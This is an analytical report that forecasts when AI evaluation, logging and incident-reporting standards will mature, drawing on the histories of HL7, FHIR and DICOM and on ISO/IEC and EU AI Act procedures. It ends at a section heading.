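# How long AI evaluation, logging and incident-reporting standards will take to mature, judged from health data standards

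## What has to mature, and how its timing can be forecast

A technical standard is a published, agreed specification that organisations can follow and be checked against. Standards set the dimensions of shipping containers, the layout of bar codes and the way hospital computers exchange blood test results. Governments now want similar standards for advanced artificial intelligence. Many recent AI rules rely on common methods for testing a model, recording what it does and reporting what goes wrong, but most of those methods are still unfinished.

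Regulators need to know how long AI evaluation, logging and incident-reporting standards will take to become everyday practice, and what they can rely on until then. Committees publish timetables, but these tend to be optimistic. Forecasts can also draw on the history of standards that are already in everyday use. Health care has one of the longest such histories. Hospitals, software makers and governments have worked on shared formats for patient data for about four decades, and most of the dates are public.

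### Testing, logging and reporting

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. An evaluation standard would fix how testers run the test and what they disclose about it. Suppose one company tells a regulator that its model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and another reports 90%. The first company tried each request once. The second tried each request in ten different wordings and counted a refusal only if the model refused all ten. If the tries are independent, the first model would refuse all ten only about 82% of the time (0.98^10), so the second model is safer. A regulator who sees only the two percentages would conclude the opposite.

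Differences like this are common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing language models, found that organisations use different protocols, allow different numbers of attempts and use different judges to mark the answers. It identified no broad safety protocol used consistently across the leading models. Disclosure is also incomplete and inconsistent. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting such tests. All three developers gave several of the recommended details, but many others appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. Weaknesses included the provision of sample test questions and the account of how testers had tried to draw out the model's full ability.

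A logging standard governs the audit log, the time-ordered record of actions in a system and who or what took them. For example, an AI agent might delete a customer's files at each of two companies. One company stores every command, with the time and the name of whoever approved it, while the other keeps only the text of the conversation. A regulator could find out whether a person approved the deletion only from the first company's records. An international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is in preparation. Genorma's *ISO/IEC AWI 24970* lists its scope as the logging capabilities an AI system should have and a common model for the information it records.

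Incident-reporting standards would settle which events count, what a report contains and how soon it is due. Without them, if one company files forty reports in a year and another files four, the first may have the more dangerous product, or it may count near misses that the second leaves out. The law does not remove this problem, because the definition of a serious incident (roughly, an event grave enough that a law requires a report) differs from one law to the next.

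### Who writes standards, and how long they may take

Standards bodies are organisations that draft and publish specifications by consensus. HL7 writes them for health data. ISO and IEC write international standards and share a committee for information technology, one part of which handles AI. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains that CEN and CENELEC lead the drafting of European AI standards at the Commission's request. Working group members are mostly volunteers from companies, universities and public agencies. ISO treats them as independent experts, but the national standards bodies cast the votes.

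The current directives of ISO/IEC (2026) lay down six main stages.

| Stage | Document | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | A 12-week ballot (8 is possible). Two-thirds of the participating members who vote must approve, and at least four or five must supply experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft | The working group's experts reach consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks, with further drafts until the chair finds consensus |
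| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | A 12-week vote. Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Final draft | A six-week vote with the same thresholds |
| Publication | International Standard | The central office publishes within six weeks |

In this process, consensus means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important stakeholder group. It does not require unanimity, and objectors have a right to be heard but no veto.

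The consultation and the two votes that follow registration take 26 weeks by default. Most of the remaining time goes to drafting and settling comments, and it varies considerably. *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training guide from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge, gives nine months for the shortest route and up to 36 months for the usual one. Under the directives, the central office cancels any project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, a limit that can be extended once by up to 12 months. An ISO standard therefore has at most about four years to get from registration to final draft, although a committee can spend up to two years on preliminary work beforehand and can propose a cancelled project again. No rule sets a time limit for what comes after publication.

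The logging standard has stayed within these limits. ISO/IEC registered it as a project on 15 March 2024, and it went to the enquiry vote in November 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage, so the text was still not final about 27 months after registration.

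Committees in a hurry can issue a lighter document, either a Technical Specification while a subject is still developing or a Publicly Available Specification when the market needs something urgently. A Publicly Available Specification needs only a simple majority in an eight-week ballot, and it expires after six years at most unless the committee converts it into another kind of document.

### Standards and legal duties

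ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Standards and Regulations Summary report v1.1* (2023) distinguishes standards, which are generally voluntary, from regulations, which must be applied. A company that ignores a voluntary standard may lose customers, but it does not break the law.

A legal duty applies whether or not a standard exists. *Article 55* of the EU's AI Act, as published by activeMind.legal, covers providers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many kinds of task, such as large language models) whose capabilities pose what the Act calls systemic risk. These providers must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. They can comply today with a form they design themselves.

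Some duties, however, depend on a standard for their content. Since 2 August 2025, the same article (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*) has required these providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". But the *EvalSafetyGap* survey, from June 2026, found no common protocol of the kind that wording suggests, so much of what would fulfil the duty is still open to argument.

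EU law links standards to legal requirements through the presumption of conformity. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request and referenced in the EU's Official Journal. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*, a high-risk AI system or general-purpose model that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, as far as the standard covers them. The standard is voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow it must show in another way that it complies. The EU also uses codes of practice for general-purpose models, but these do not carry the presumption, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Depending on standards can also delay the law. The same regulation postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the standards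 were late.

### Four dates for one standard

"The standard exists" can therefore mean several things, so this report distinguishes four milestones. *Start of work* is the day a standards body registers or publicly presents the project. *First publication* is the day it issues a version that people may implement, including a version for trial use. The *binding date* is the day from which a law or regulator requires the standard, or from which a duty that depends on it applies. A standard is mature only once it reaches *routine use*, which begins when most of the organisations concerned use it in daily work and others can use the results.

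In a hypothetical example, a standards body registers a project for a standard AI incident report form in 2027 and issues a trial version in 2029. A law makes the form compulsory from 2032. By 2037 most AI companies file it routinely, and regulators in different countries can pool the reports. The standard therefore exists in 2029, but the reports still cannot be compared in 2034. The order of these stages can also vary. For the evaluation duty in the AI Act, the binding date came first.

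American health officials have long made similar distinctions. The federal health IT office maintains a public list of health data standards, the Interoperability Standards Advisory. The advisory's guide, *ISA Structure*, describes separate ratings for how far a standard has moved through its approval process, whether anyone runs it in production, how widely the field has adopted it and whether federal rules require it. The *Introduction to the 2026 Interoperability Standards Advisory Reference Edition* (2026) still includes these ratings.

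The guide also shows that adoption is the hardest milestone to put a date on. It calls its adoption rating a "best guess", based on expert feedback, public comments and how long a standard has been in regulation. Because time in regulation feeds into the rating, using the rating to test whether legal force speeds up adoption is partly circular. Direct counts of use, where they exist, are much better evidence.

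### Forecasting from past cases

Reference-class forecasting starts from how long similar past projects took, then adjusts for what is different about the new one. Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023) excerpts an interview in which the psychologist explains the method's origin. In the 1970s, Kahneman was writing a school textbook with colleagues in Israel and asked each of them to estimate independently when they would finish. Their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert rated their own team slightly below average.

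The expert already knew all this when giving an estimate in line with everyone else's. Forecasters call an estimate built from the details of the project at hand the inside view, and one built from the record of similar projects the outside view. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that the team carried on and finished after eight years, but schools rarely used the result. For standards too, an average taken only from those that succeeded will be too optimistic, since it leaves out the ones that were abandoned. Even a standard that is finished may go unused.

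In Flyvbjerg's description of the method, the forecaster picks a class of past projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, works out the spread of outcomes in that class, and places the new project within it. This moves the best guess towards the class average and widens the range of uncertainty towards the range of the class. If a committee expects routine use in three years and comparable standards took twelve on average, the forecast starts at twelve and moves towards three only as far as such committees' past guesses have predicted the actual times.

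Starting from the record of similar projects is most useful where insiders are consistently optimistic. In Flyvbjerg's data on transport projects, rail lines cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, and cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg blames a mixture of honest optimism and deliberate understatement by people who want their project approved. Standards committees have a further reason to set early dates. Under the ISO/IEC directives, their target dates are supposed to match the shortest possible development times, so an official timetable describes the best case.

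Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes and that a suitable class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies. Both limits are relevant to AI. In the same interview, Kahneman advised trying more than one class. If the resulting estimates agree, they are probably about right, but otherwise the forecaster has more thinking to do.

### Health data as the reference class

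Health data standards are a reasonable first candidate. Mistakes in health data, like mistakes in AI, can injure people. Thousands of organisations have to adopt the same specification, often against their short-term commercial interest. Lawmakers have intervened repeatedly, sometimes before the standard was ready and sometimes long after. The standards also have different histories in different areas, such as clinical records, medical images, billing codes and reports of drug side effects, so they offer some of the variety that Kahneman recommended.

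*Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons for AI from nanomaterials, European environmental data, the telegraph and the internet rather than from health data. The cases suggest different lessons. Delegates from twenty nations agreed on common telegraph rules in 1865, while the network was still growing, but the EU's 2007 rules for environmental data suited static datasets and were a poor fit for the live sensors that came later. The article does not measure how long each case took, so the cases do not yet give a range of durations.

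Health data standards may be a poor guide to AI timing for two reasons. The main one is that AI models change within months, while a blood test result is much the same kind of thing it was in 1990. The other is that a handful of companies build the most advanced models, which could make agreement far quicker than it was among hospitals or could let one company block it by refusing.

Daniel Vreeman, who heads both standards development and AI at HL7, compared AI standards with health data standards in a November 2025 article, *Building the Standards Infrastructure for Healthcare AI*. He looked back on more than a decade of work on FHIR, HL7's current standard for exchanging health data, and credited its success above all to the open community around it. He wrote that HL7 turns a general wish for traceable AI decisions into a technical specification, but that it is not a regulator and others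 must decide how to use the information.

The most useful passage for a forecaster is about provenance, the record of where data came from. Almost everyone in health care agreed that it was needed, but each organisation built its own version internally because few had a business reason to share one. Vreeman thinks AI is changing that, partly because some academic medical centres now run more than 200 AI models while many organisations lack standard ways to validate them. Vreeman calls standard provenance for AI models inevitable, but expects the process to be uneven and messy, and leaves open whether it will arrive before or after a catastrophic failure. Vreeman gives no date, and belongs to an organisation that would write the standards.

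It also answers a narrower question than the one about advanced AI in general. HL7's current project on AI transparency covers matters such as tagging data that an AI system has influenced and documenting the model behind it, and it can build on FHIR, which many hospitals already use. A test of whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a weapon has no widely used standard to build on. For that reason alone, standards for AI in health care should mature sooner than standards for advanced AI in general.

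## Clinical records: from HL7 version 2 to FHIR

HL7 has written three generations of standards for exchanging clinical records. Version 2, begun in 1987, spread through hospitals in about ten years although no law required it. Version 3 was much more rigorous and took about nine years to finish, but few American hospitals used any of it except one document format. FHIR, the current generation, had a trial version within two and a half years, but American software makers did not have to deliver it until eleven years after work began. One organisation wrote all three, so the differences between them probably come more from design, cost and law than from who sat on the committees.

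### Version 2: cheap and loose

In the 1970s hospital departments began buying their own computers. The laboratory's computer could not exchange data with the one in billing, so nurses walked from terminal to terminal. A custom link between two systems cost $100,000 to $500,000 and could take months to build, according to Spronk's *The early history of health Level 7* (2026), which draws on interviews with HL7's founders.

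One founder, Donald Simborg, ran computing at the University of California's hospital in San Francisco. By 1981 four systems there, each from a different manufacturer, were exchanging messages in a common format. Simborg started a company to sell a similar network. The company struggled, and in 1985 its board decided that success depended on a message format that no company owned. A meeting in March 1987 founded HL7, and version 1 followed in October.

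Six months is very fast for a standard. About a dozen people wrote this one, mostly customers and partners of Simborg's company, and they started from formats that hospitals already used. Members approved version 2.0 by a show of hands, and in 1988 it was used mainly for demonstrations. Version 2.1, which added laboratory results, came out in June 1990. Counted from the first work in San Francisco in 1976, the standard took 14 years rather than three. An AI standard could also be quick to publish if it starts from a format several companies already share.

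Here is one line of a version 2 message reporting a blood glucose test, shortened from an example in Spronk's *HL7 Message examples* (2025):

```
OBX|1|SN|1554-5^GLUCOSE||^182|mg/dl|70_105|H|||F
```

OBX marks a segment that carries an observation, and vertical bars separate its fields. A field's position determines its meaning. The third field after the label holds a code for the test and the fifth holds the result, 182. The unit and the normal range come next, then H for "high" and, at the end, F for "final". Two bars with nothing between them mark an empty field.

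HL7 acknowledges, in a comparison of version 2 with FHIR, that most version 2 data elements are optional and that two hospitals in the same situation may put the same information in different places. For example, one laboratory might report a glucose test with the code 1554-5, which means the patient had fasted for twelve hours, while another might send a general glucose code and mention the fasting in a free-text note. A program that read only the general code would miss the fasting, and might treat a result of 110, slightly high for someone who has fasted, as an ordinary reading after lunch.

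Hospitals can also add their own segments, with names that begin with Z. A third laboratory could record fasting in a segment called ZFS. The receiving software can't interpret that segment until someone at the laboratory explains it, and another hospital may already use ZFS for something else.

Each new connection was therefore a separate project. Beeler (1998) wrote in *HL7 Version 3* that a single interface could take many weeks of an analyst's time, because the two sides had to agree which optional fields to use and check that they interpreted them the same way. The large number of optional parts also ruled out rigorous conformance testing.

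Hospitals adopted version 2 anyway because it was better than what they had. In the early 1990s, HL7 promoted it by claiming that an interface would cost about $10,000 instead of $100,000. A hospital with ten systems that all exchanged data with one another would need 45 links, so its total would fall from $4.5 million to $450,000. Large vendors thought HL7 was wildly exaggerating how easy its interfaces were, though they earned money from custom ones and had a motive to object. Spronk reports that several joined HL7 between 1989 and 1991, largely to monitor a competitive threat. Meanwhile, hospitals began to require HL7 support from their suppliers.

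By 1997 HL7 had 1,700 members, and Beeler described its standards as widely used in both inpatient and outpatient care. Because this is an insider's impression rather than a count, the estimate of ten years to routine use is rough. The estimate is also for a loose standard. An AI incident report with mostly optional fields might spread just as fast, but regulators would then spend weeks working out what each company's reports meant.

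### Version 3: a shared model that few adopted

HL7 responded to these problems by defining the content of health care before the messages. In version 2, each committee looked after its own segments, and nobody systematically checked them against the other committees' segments. In version 3, every message had to draw its content from one common description of health care, the Reference Information Model, which defined classes such as patients, orders and results, their attributes and the relations between them. A committee would use the model to derive one exact format for each kind of exchange, with no optional fields. Testers could then check whether a product followed the standard.

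Agreeing on one model for all of health care was slow. Each committee proposed changes for its own field, then defended them at a "harmonisation" meeting where representatives of all the committees voted. By 1999 the model had 130 classes and 987 attributes, according to Spronk's *History of the HL7 RIM and HL7 version 3* (2022). A redesign then cut it to fewer than two dozen classes, largely by moving the complexity into lists of coded terms.

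Beeler dates the formal start of version 3 to 1994 and reports a plan to begin publishing specifications in 1998. The first non-draft version of the model came out in 2001, and the model became normative (a finished standard that implementers can rely on) in 2003. According to HL7's *Package Note to Readers* (2005), the package of version 3 standards still contained a mix of approved standards, standards awaiting final approval and drafts for trial use.

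By 2011, national data exchanges in England, the Netherlands, Finland, Estonia and parts of Canada used version 3 messages. Spronk found very low adoption in the United States, apart from clinical documents and a drug-labelling format that regulators required. *A Brief & Opinionated History of Healthcare Standards* (healthapiguy, 2019), a practitioner's account first written for the health data company Redox, blames cost and a lack of need. Vendors had already paid for version 2 interfaces that worked. Switching to version 3 meant hiring experts in the shared model and rebuilding those interfaces, often to do the same job.

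Grahame Grieve, who had helped lead the work on version 3's methods, published two opposite verdicts on version 3 at Health Intersections within a week in August 2011. *HL7 can have a fresh look because v3 succeeded* pointed to the national health IT leaders who cared enough to help HL7 rethink its direction. *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* argued that version 3 had failed as a general solution, although it could work with enough skill and resources and was the best choice for some purposes, including clinical documents.

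The format for those documents, the Clinical Document Architecture (CDA), was the main part of version 3 to survive. A CDA file is a whole document, such as a hospital discharge summary, that combines human-readable text with coded data that software can process. A small clinic can display just the text, while a more advanced system can also import the medications and allergies. CDA competed mainly with paper, since doctors mostly sent such summaries by fax, whereas version 3 messages had to compete with version 2 interfaces that hospitals already owned.

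### How FHIR works

FHIR, short for Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources, divides health data into small packages called resources. Each resource describes one thing, such as a patient, a prescription or a test result, and there is even one for the audit record of who did what with the data. This is the same glucose result as a FHIR resource, shortened from Spronk's example and written in JSON, a common format for web data:

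```
{ "resourceType": "Observation",
  "status": "final",
  "code": { "coding": [ { "code": "1554-5",
                          "display": "Glucose, 12 hours fasting" } ] },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/555-44-4444" },
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 182, "unit": "mg/dL" },
  "interpretation": [ { "coding": [ { "code": "H" } ] } ],
  "referenceRange": [ { "low": { "value": 70 },
                        "high": { "value": 105 } } ] }
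```

Every value now has a label, so its meaning no longer depends on counting bars. A programmer who has never worked in health care can guess most of it. The resource also has its own web address, and an app can ask for it much as a browser asks for a page:

```
GET /Observation?patient=555-44-4444&code=1554-5
```

If the hospital's server accepts the app's credentials, it returns only that patient's fasting glucose results. In version 2, by contrast, the laboratory's system typically sends a message without a request when something happens, such as the completion of a test, and the receiving system has to be ready for it.

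The example also shows that correctly formatted data can be wrong. In Spronk's published FHIR version, the interpretation code is N, for "normal", although 182 is far above the range and the version 2 message has H. Both codes are valid, so a check of the format alone would accept either. An AI company could likewise file a correctly formatted incident report that rated a serious event as minor.

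HL7 describes version 2 and FHIR as similarly flexible at the international level, with most elements optional in both. FHIR has a smaller core because HL7 tries to include only what the vast majority of systems will support. Anything else goes into an extension, which carries a web address where the receiver can look up what it means. Countries or projects can publish a profile, a set of additional rules on how to use FHIR for a particular purpose. Few people used version 2's profiles, but FHIR's software tools have profiles built in. Local agreements still exist under FHIR, but other people can find and reuse them.

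### From first draft to federal deadline

The start of work on FHIR is best dated to 11 September 2011, when an HL7 working group accepted the project, according to Ringholm's *Five years of FHIR* (2016), by an early participant. HL7's *Version History* (2014) dates the first publication to 3 February 2014. Other accounts differ. Grieve (2014), in *FHIR*, a presentation to a federal task force, dated the first example to July 2011 and the first draft standard to January 2014. *Clinical, technical, and implementation characteristics of real-world health applications using FHIR* (Griffin, He and colleagues, 2022) gives 2012 as the year of FHIR's creation, and the oldest version in HL7's archive is from 14 May 2012.

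| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | HL7 working group accepts the project |
| May 2012 | Oldest version in HL7's archive |
| February 2014 | First trial version |
| December 2014 | Argonaut, a project to speed up FHIR's use, is new |
| September 2015 | Second trial version |
| 2016 | Congress passes the 21st Century Cures Act |
| March 2017 | Release 3, with a guide for American users |
| December 2018 | Release 4, the first with normative content |
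| May 2020 | Federal rule under the Cures Act appears |
| 31 December 2022 | Deadline for software developers |

Grieve wrote the first draft between May and August 2011, alongside a day job, and at times doubted that HL7 would adopt it. The timing helped, because HL7 was already looking for a new direction and, according to Ringholm, people implementing version 3 were rather cynical. FHIR could also reuse much of version 3's work on data types and vocabularies. Ringholm judges that FHIR's resources would have been much harder to bring to maturity without the earlier models. FHIR's 29 months from start of work to first publication therefore depended on a lot of earlier work, as version 1's six months had.

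HL7 published the trial version early and expected to correct it. Health Intersections' *FHIR DSTU is published* (2014) called it "effectively a beta", though stable enough for production. Some corrections were to basic errors, such as a software fault, reported by HL7 in September 2014, that had made all the JSON examples in the specification wrong when they were generated.

The Argonaut project began that December. Its participants worked out how to apply FHIR in American practice, and the US Core guide turned their agreements into a common national profile, as HL7's *FHIR Release 3 Posted* (2017) explains. Health Intersections' *#FHIR Updates* (2014) had predicted that full consensus on a first normative version of FHIR would come slowly, and it took four more years. Between Releases 3 and 4 alone, HL7 applied nearly 3,000 change proposals, more than 1,000 of them substantive.

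Even then, only part of FHIR was final. *HL7 Publishes FHIR® Release 4* (Ribick, 2019) lists the normative parts as the web interface, the data formats, some of the supporting framework, and two key resources, Patient and Observation. Future changes to these parts should not break existing software. FHIR took a little over seven years from the start of work to its first normative content, compared with about nine for version 3's model. The larger difference was that developers could use a trial version of FHIR for almost five of those years. For AI standards too, the date of a usable trial version may matter more than the date of the final text.

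The Cures Act made it national policy to give patients and clinicians electronic access to records through standard interfaces. The federal health IT office, ONC, turned this into a detailed rule in 2020. The rule named FHIR Release 4 and applied to developers of certified health record software, which had passed federal testing. After a pandemic extension, developers had until 31 December 2022 to give their customers the new interface. Hospitals and clinicians in the main Medicare programmes were to use the updated software from 2023, according to ONC's *On the Road to Cures Update* (2022).

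FHIR took eleven years and three months to get from the start of work to the binding date. Nearly nine of those years came after the first publication, so a forecaster who looked only at HL7's drafting would have missed most of the wait.

### Availability and use

By the time of the deadline, most American hospitals had owned FHIR-capable software for years. ONC found that in 2019, 84% of hospitals and 61% of clinicians had certified software with a FHIR interface. The 87% figure also cited for hospitals is ONC's 2018 estimate of the maximum share that could have it.

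To get these numbers, ONC took the certified products that hospitals and clinicians in Medicare's Promoting Interoperability Program had reported using, and checked the products' documentation for FHIR support. This is good evidence of what was installed, though it may be an undercount because some organisations did not report. But a hospital counts towards the 84% even if no outside app has ever connected to its server. Many installations also needed an upgrade from FHIR Release 2 to Release 4.

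Nine leading developers accounted for nearly all of this, supplying 99% of the hospital installations in ONC's data. The largest, Epic, served 32% of all hospitals. In August 2022, before that year's deadline, ONC reported that only about 5% of developers had certified the new interface, but that those developers' products reached roughly 66% of inpatient users and 77% of outpatient users. The best-known AI models also come from a handful of companies, so a standard for AI logs could become available to most users quickly once those companies support it. Regulators would still need staff and software to use the logs.

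There is less evidence about what people do with FHIR. Griffin and colleagues searched app stores, publications and other sources for programs that read health data through FHIR, and found 1,192 candidates. They then surveyed developers between August 2021 and April 2022 and got usable answers about 112 apps. Half of these were in full use at more than one site. Another 31 were pilots, and 23 ran only at the site where they were developed. Most used Release 4, but 15 still used one of the first two trial versions.

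Only a quarter of the developers contacted by email responded, and those with a working product may have been more likely to respond, so the true share in full use could well be lower. The survey also counted apps rather than data, so an app with twenty users has the same weight as one with a million. It ended before the federal deadline, so it cannot show the effect of the 2020 rule. An earlier study that Griffin and colleagues cite followed five public app galleries and found 112 apps with FHIR support in 2019 and 161 in 2021. That 44% growth in two years is rapid, but the numbers are small for a country where more than four in five hospitals already had the interface.

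FHIR did not fully replace version 2. In its documentation for a later FHIR release, HL7 still described version 2 as one of its most widely adopted standards and prominent in inpatient settings throughout the world. A version 2 link between a hospital's laboratory and its wards works, and replacing it costs money. FHIR's clearest advantage is in newer tasks, such as letting a patient's phone collect records from several hospitals.

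A data format was not enough for nationwide exchange between organisations, because hospitals had joined different regional and commercial networks, which had to agree on whom to trust and on what terms. The Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement (TEFCA) provides common rules for connecting these networks, so that a doctor on one can request records from another. CMS's *A Brief History of Federal Interoperability Efforts* says that TEFCA's version 1.0 came out in 2022 and that the first networks began onboarding in 2023, seven years after the Cures Act.

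FHIR was not central to TEFCA at first, and in 2022 ONC described a separate roadmap for adding FHIR-based exchange, timed to follow the software deadline. A hospital can therefore exchange records nationally through TEFCA without using FHIR, so the total number of records exchanged would overstate FHIR's share. A better measure would be how many hospitals answer FHIR requests from other organisations in an ordinary week, and how often the recipients can use the data they receive.

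On these figures, FHIR was available in most American hospitals eight years after work on it began. Routine use is harder to date, but the app survey gives little reason to put it before the end of 2022, so eleven years is best treated as the minimum time to reach it.

### Incentive payments and design

The HITECH Act of 2009, passed before FHIR existed, created Meaningful Use, a federal programme that paid hospitals and doctors who adopted certified electronic records and used them in specified ways. The programme later became Promoting Interoperability, which supplied ONC's 2019 data. HITECH deserves some credit for FHIR's spread, because FHIR would have had little to connect to if hospitals had still kept their records on paper.

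According to healthapiguy, the first stage of Meaningful Use let vendors choose between two competing formats for patient summaries. One of them, based on CDA, was poorly defined and had few examples, and vendors implemented it in different ways. The second stage specified a tighter version, C-CDA, and required providers to exchange such documents regularly when patients moved between them, which ended the competition between formats. Money alone had not produced a common format, and it took a rule that picked one. Still, healthapiguy also credits C-CDA's success to its usefulness, since it replaced millions of faxes a year.

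In its 2022 update, ONC called the industry's adoption of FHIR tremendous and stressed that the requirement to offer a standard FHIR interface had not yet fully taken effect. This supports the view that adoption was due mostly to FHIR's design. FHIR used familiar web technology, developers could try it early, and the leading vendors had all chosen to support it.

But the vendors were also subject to regulation. In 2019 the Medicare programme for the first time required participants to use software certified to a newer set of criteria, which included an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to request data from another. Vendors did not have to build that API with FHIR, so ONC had to check their documentation to find out which of them had. Of the hospitals that ONC had expected to be able to adopt a FHIR-capable product, 97% did so in that first year. Most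 likely, vendors chose FHIR because of its design, and hospitals installed it when they did because of the Medicare requirement. Such a high rate is hard to explain by enthusiasm for a data format. ONC's data cannot prove this explanation, because they come from participants in the programme and include no comparable group of hospitals without the requirement.

Version 2 was in wide use by 1997, twelve years before HITECH, because each hospital that adopted it could save money on its next interface, even if few others did. Many of the benefits of AI evaluation and incident-reporting standards go to regulators and the public, so companies have less reason to adopt them voluntarily. Relying on governments alone is also risky. National programmes put version 3 messages into service in several countries, but work on version 3 dwindled to almost nothing once developers had FHIR.

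## Medical images: how DICOM spread among a few manufacturers

DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard for storing and sending medical images, spread slowly even though a few companies made most of the equipment. Only 21 companies belonged to the trade association section that voted on it. Radiologists and manufacturers published a first version within two years of starting work, but it took about 23 years for half of American hospitals to have a digital image archive.

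### From a cable to a network

In 1980 hardly anyone except a scanner's manufacturer could decode or print the scanner's images, according to DICOM's *History*. To change this, the American College of Radiology (ACR), representing the doctors, set up a joint committee with the National Electrical Manufacturers Association (NEMA), representing the companies. NEMA's *DICOM PS3.1 2019e* dates the committee to 1983, but the committee's own brochure from the 1990s, *The DICOM V3.0 Standard*, gives 1984.

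The first version came out in 1985 and the second in 1988. Both described an image with a list of numbered tags, each followed by a value such as the patient's name or the type of scanner. They also specified a 50-pin plug for a cable that carried 16 bits at a time and could connect only two devices. A hospital could link its CT scanner to a workstation this way, but it needed another cable for its MRI scanner. Connecting either scanner to a network took an extra device.

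According to JIRA, the Japanese imaging manufacturers' association, the early versions had their own signal lines, timing and error checks, while the third used ordinary network technology for all of these. A manufacturer that adopted version 1 therefore had to build special hardware, which was useful only if other companies built it too.

Few manufacturers adopted the ACR-NEMA standard. Horii, Hill and colleagues (1990) reported in *ACR-NEMA standards activity* that products beyond the prototype stage were only just appearing, five years after the standard was published. Version 2 was first demonstrated in May 1990. Diagnostic Imaging's *DICOM approval sets stage for vendor connectivity* (1993) concluded that version 2 was "never adopted on a wide scale". In Japan, many manufacturers adopted its tags, but mainly to organise the image databases inside their own products.

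The committee had little to build on in 1985. Ethernet, now the usual wired office network, became a formal standard only that year, according to a timeline by DICOM's editor (Clunie, 2017, *DICOM*). By 1993 such networks were well established, and the committee rewrote its standard to run over TCP/IP, the basic protocols of the internet. The tags and message format changed much less. A standard for AI logs could have a similar history if it specified the details of today's agent software. Companies might soon replace those details but keep the standard's vocabulary for describing events.

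Version 3, the first called DICOM, also lets devices negotiate. When a scanner contacts an archive, the two first agree on which tasks they will perform and how they will encode the data. *Medical Image Format FAQ* explains that every device must support one default encoding, so the scanner can send uncompressed images if the archive can't read compressed ones.

In October 1993, 18 of the 21 companies voted for the new version, one abstained and two did not vote. Many manufacturers had products available by the radiologists' annual meeting at the end of that year. More than 40 companies joined a DICOM demonstration at the 1995 meeting.

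### What a manufacturer declares

No manufacturer has to support all of DICOM. Anyone who claims to follow it must, however, publish a conformance statement, a declaration of which parts a product supports. Each entry names a service, such as storing CT images, and the product's role in it. A "user" requests the service and a "provider" performs it. Clunie gives sample statements for a CT scanner and an archive, which a buyer could compare like this:

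| Service | CT scanner | Archive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store CT images | User | Provider | The scanner can send images to the archive |
| Storage commitment | User | Not listed | The archive can't confirm that it has taken charge of the images |
| Patient worklist | User | Not listed | The scanner must get its list of patients from another system |
| Search and retrieve | Not listed | Provider | A workstation could fetch images from the archive, but the scanner can't |

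The second row could matter when an archive fails to save every image. For example, the scanner might send 200 images and the archive save only 198. Without a storage commitment, the scanner might delete its own copies to free up space before anyone notices the loss.

In 1993 two people close to the work disagreed about how much these statements would achieve. Steven Horii, the committee's co-chair, thought two products with matching statements would very probably be able to communicate. Wayne DeJarnette, whose company was developing DICOM software, thought products bought from two companies at the time had little chance of working together seamlessly. They were partly talking about different things, since a workstation may be able to fetch an image but have no information about when it is ready or where the hospital will archive it.

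A conformance statement is also only the manufacturer's own claim. Larobina (2023), in *Thirty Years of the DICOM Standard*, points out that DICOM has no certification scheme, and says early products differed because manufacturers could choose which parts of the standard to implement. Much of the content was optional too. By Clunie's count, only two of the 44 MRI-specific attributes in the original definition of an MRI image were mandatory. Software often had to guess the type of MRI image from the scanner's timing settings. A later definition makes 94 of 103 attributes mandatory, but only some manufacturers use it.

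AI developers could publish similar statements listing the parts of an evaluation standard they had followed. These would be quick to introduce and would make omissions visible, but someone would still have to check the claims.

### Testing against competitors' products

To make these products work together, two American societies, one for radiology (RSNA) and one for health IT (HIMSS), invited 13 companies to a workshop in October 1998. Wirsz recalls in *IHE 20 Year Volunteer Perspective* that the main question was why manufacturers couldn't "just make standards work in clinical practice". The resulting initiative, Integrating the Healthcare Enterprise (IHE), writes profiles similar to those for FHIR. Each profile specifies how each system must use DICOM and HL7 for one task, such as scheduling a scan and storing its images.

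Companies then bring their products to a week-long "connectathon" and try to connect them with each other's. The first took place in 1999, ahead of a public demonstration with 47 systems from 23 companies (24 in some accounts). The October 2000 event drew 33 companies with 68 systems, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Vendors fine-tune integration issues at IHE 'connectathon'* (2000). By 2007, a company had to test each profile with three other participants to get credit for it (For The Record, 2007). Companies also published which profiles their products supported, and IHE encouraged hospitals to cite these profiles when inviting bids.

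Such tests are better evidence than a company's own statement, though it matters who takes part. In a trial in September 1993, six DICOM implementations all communicated successfully, but all six were based on software from the same institute. The trial was therefore weak evidence that companies reading the standard independently would interpret it the same way. IHE Europe also warns in *The IHE Connectathon* that successful connectathon results do not imply that a product is ready for the market.

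### Buyers who required DICOM

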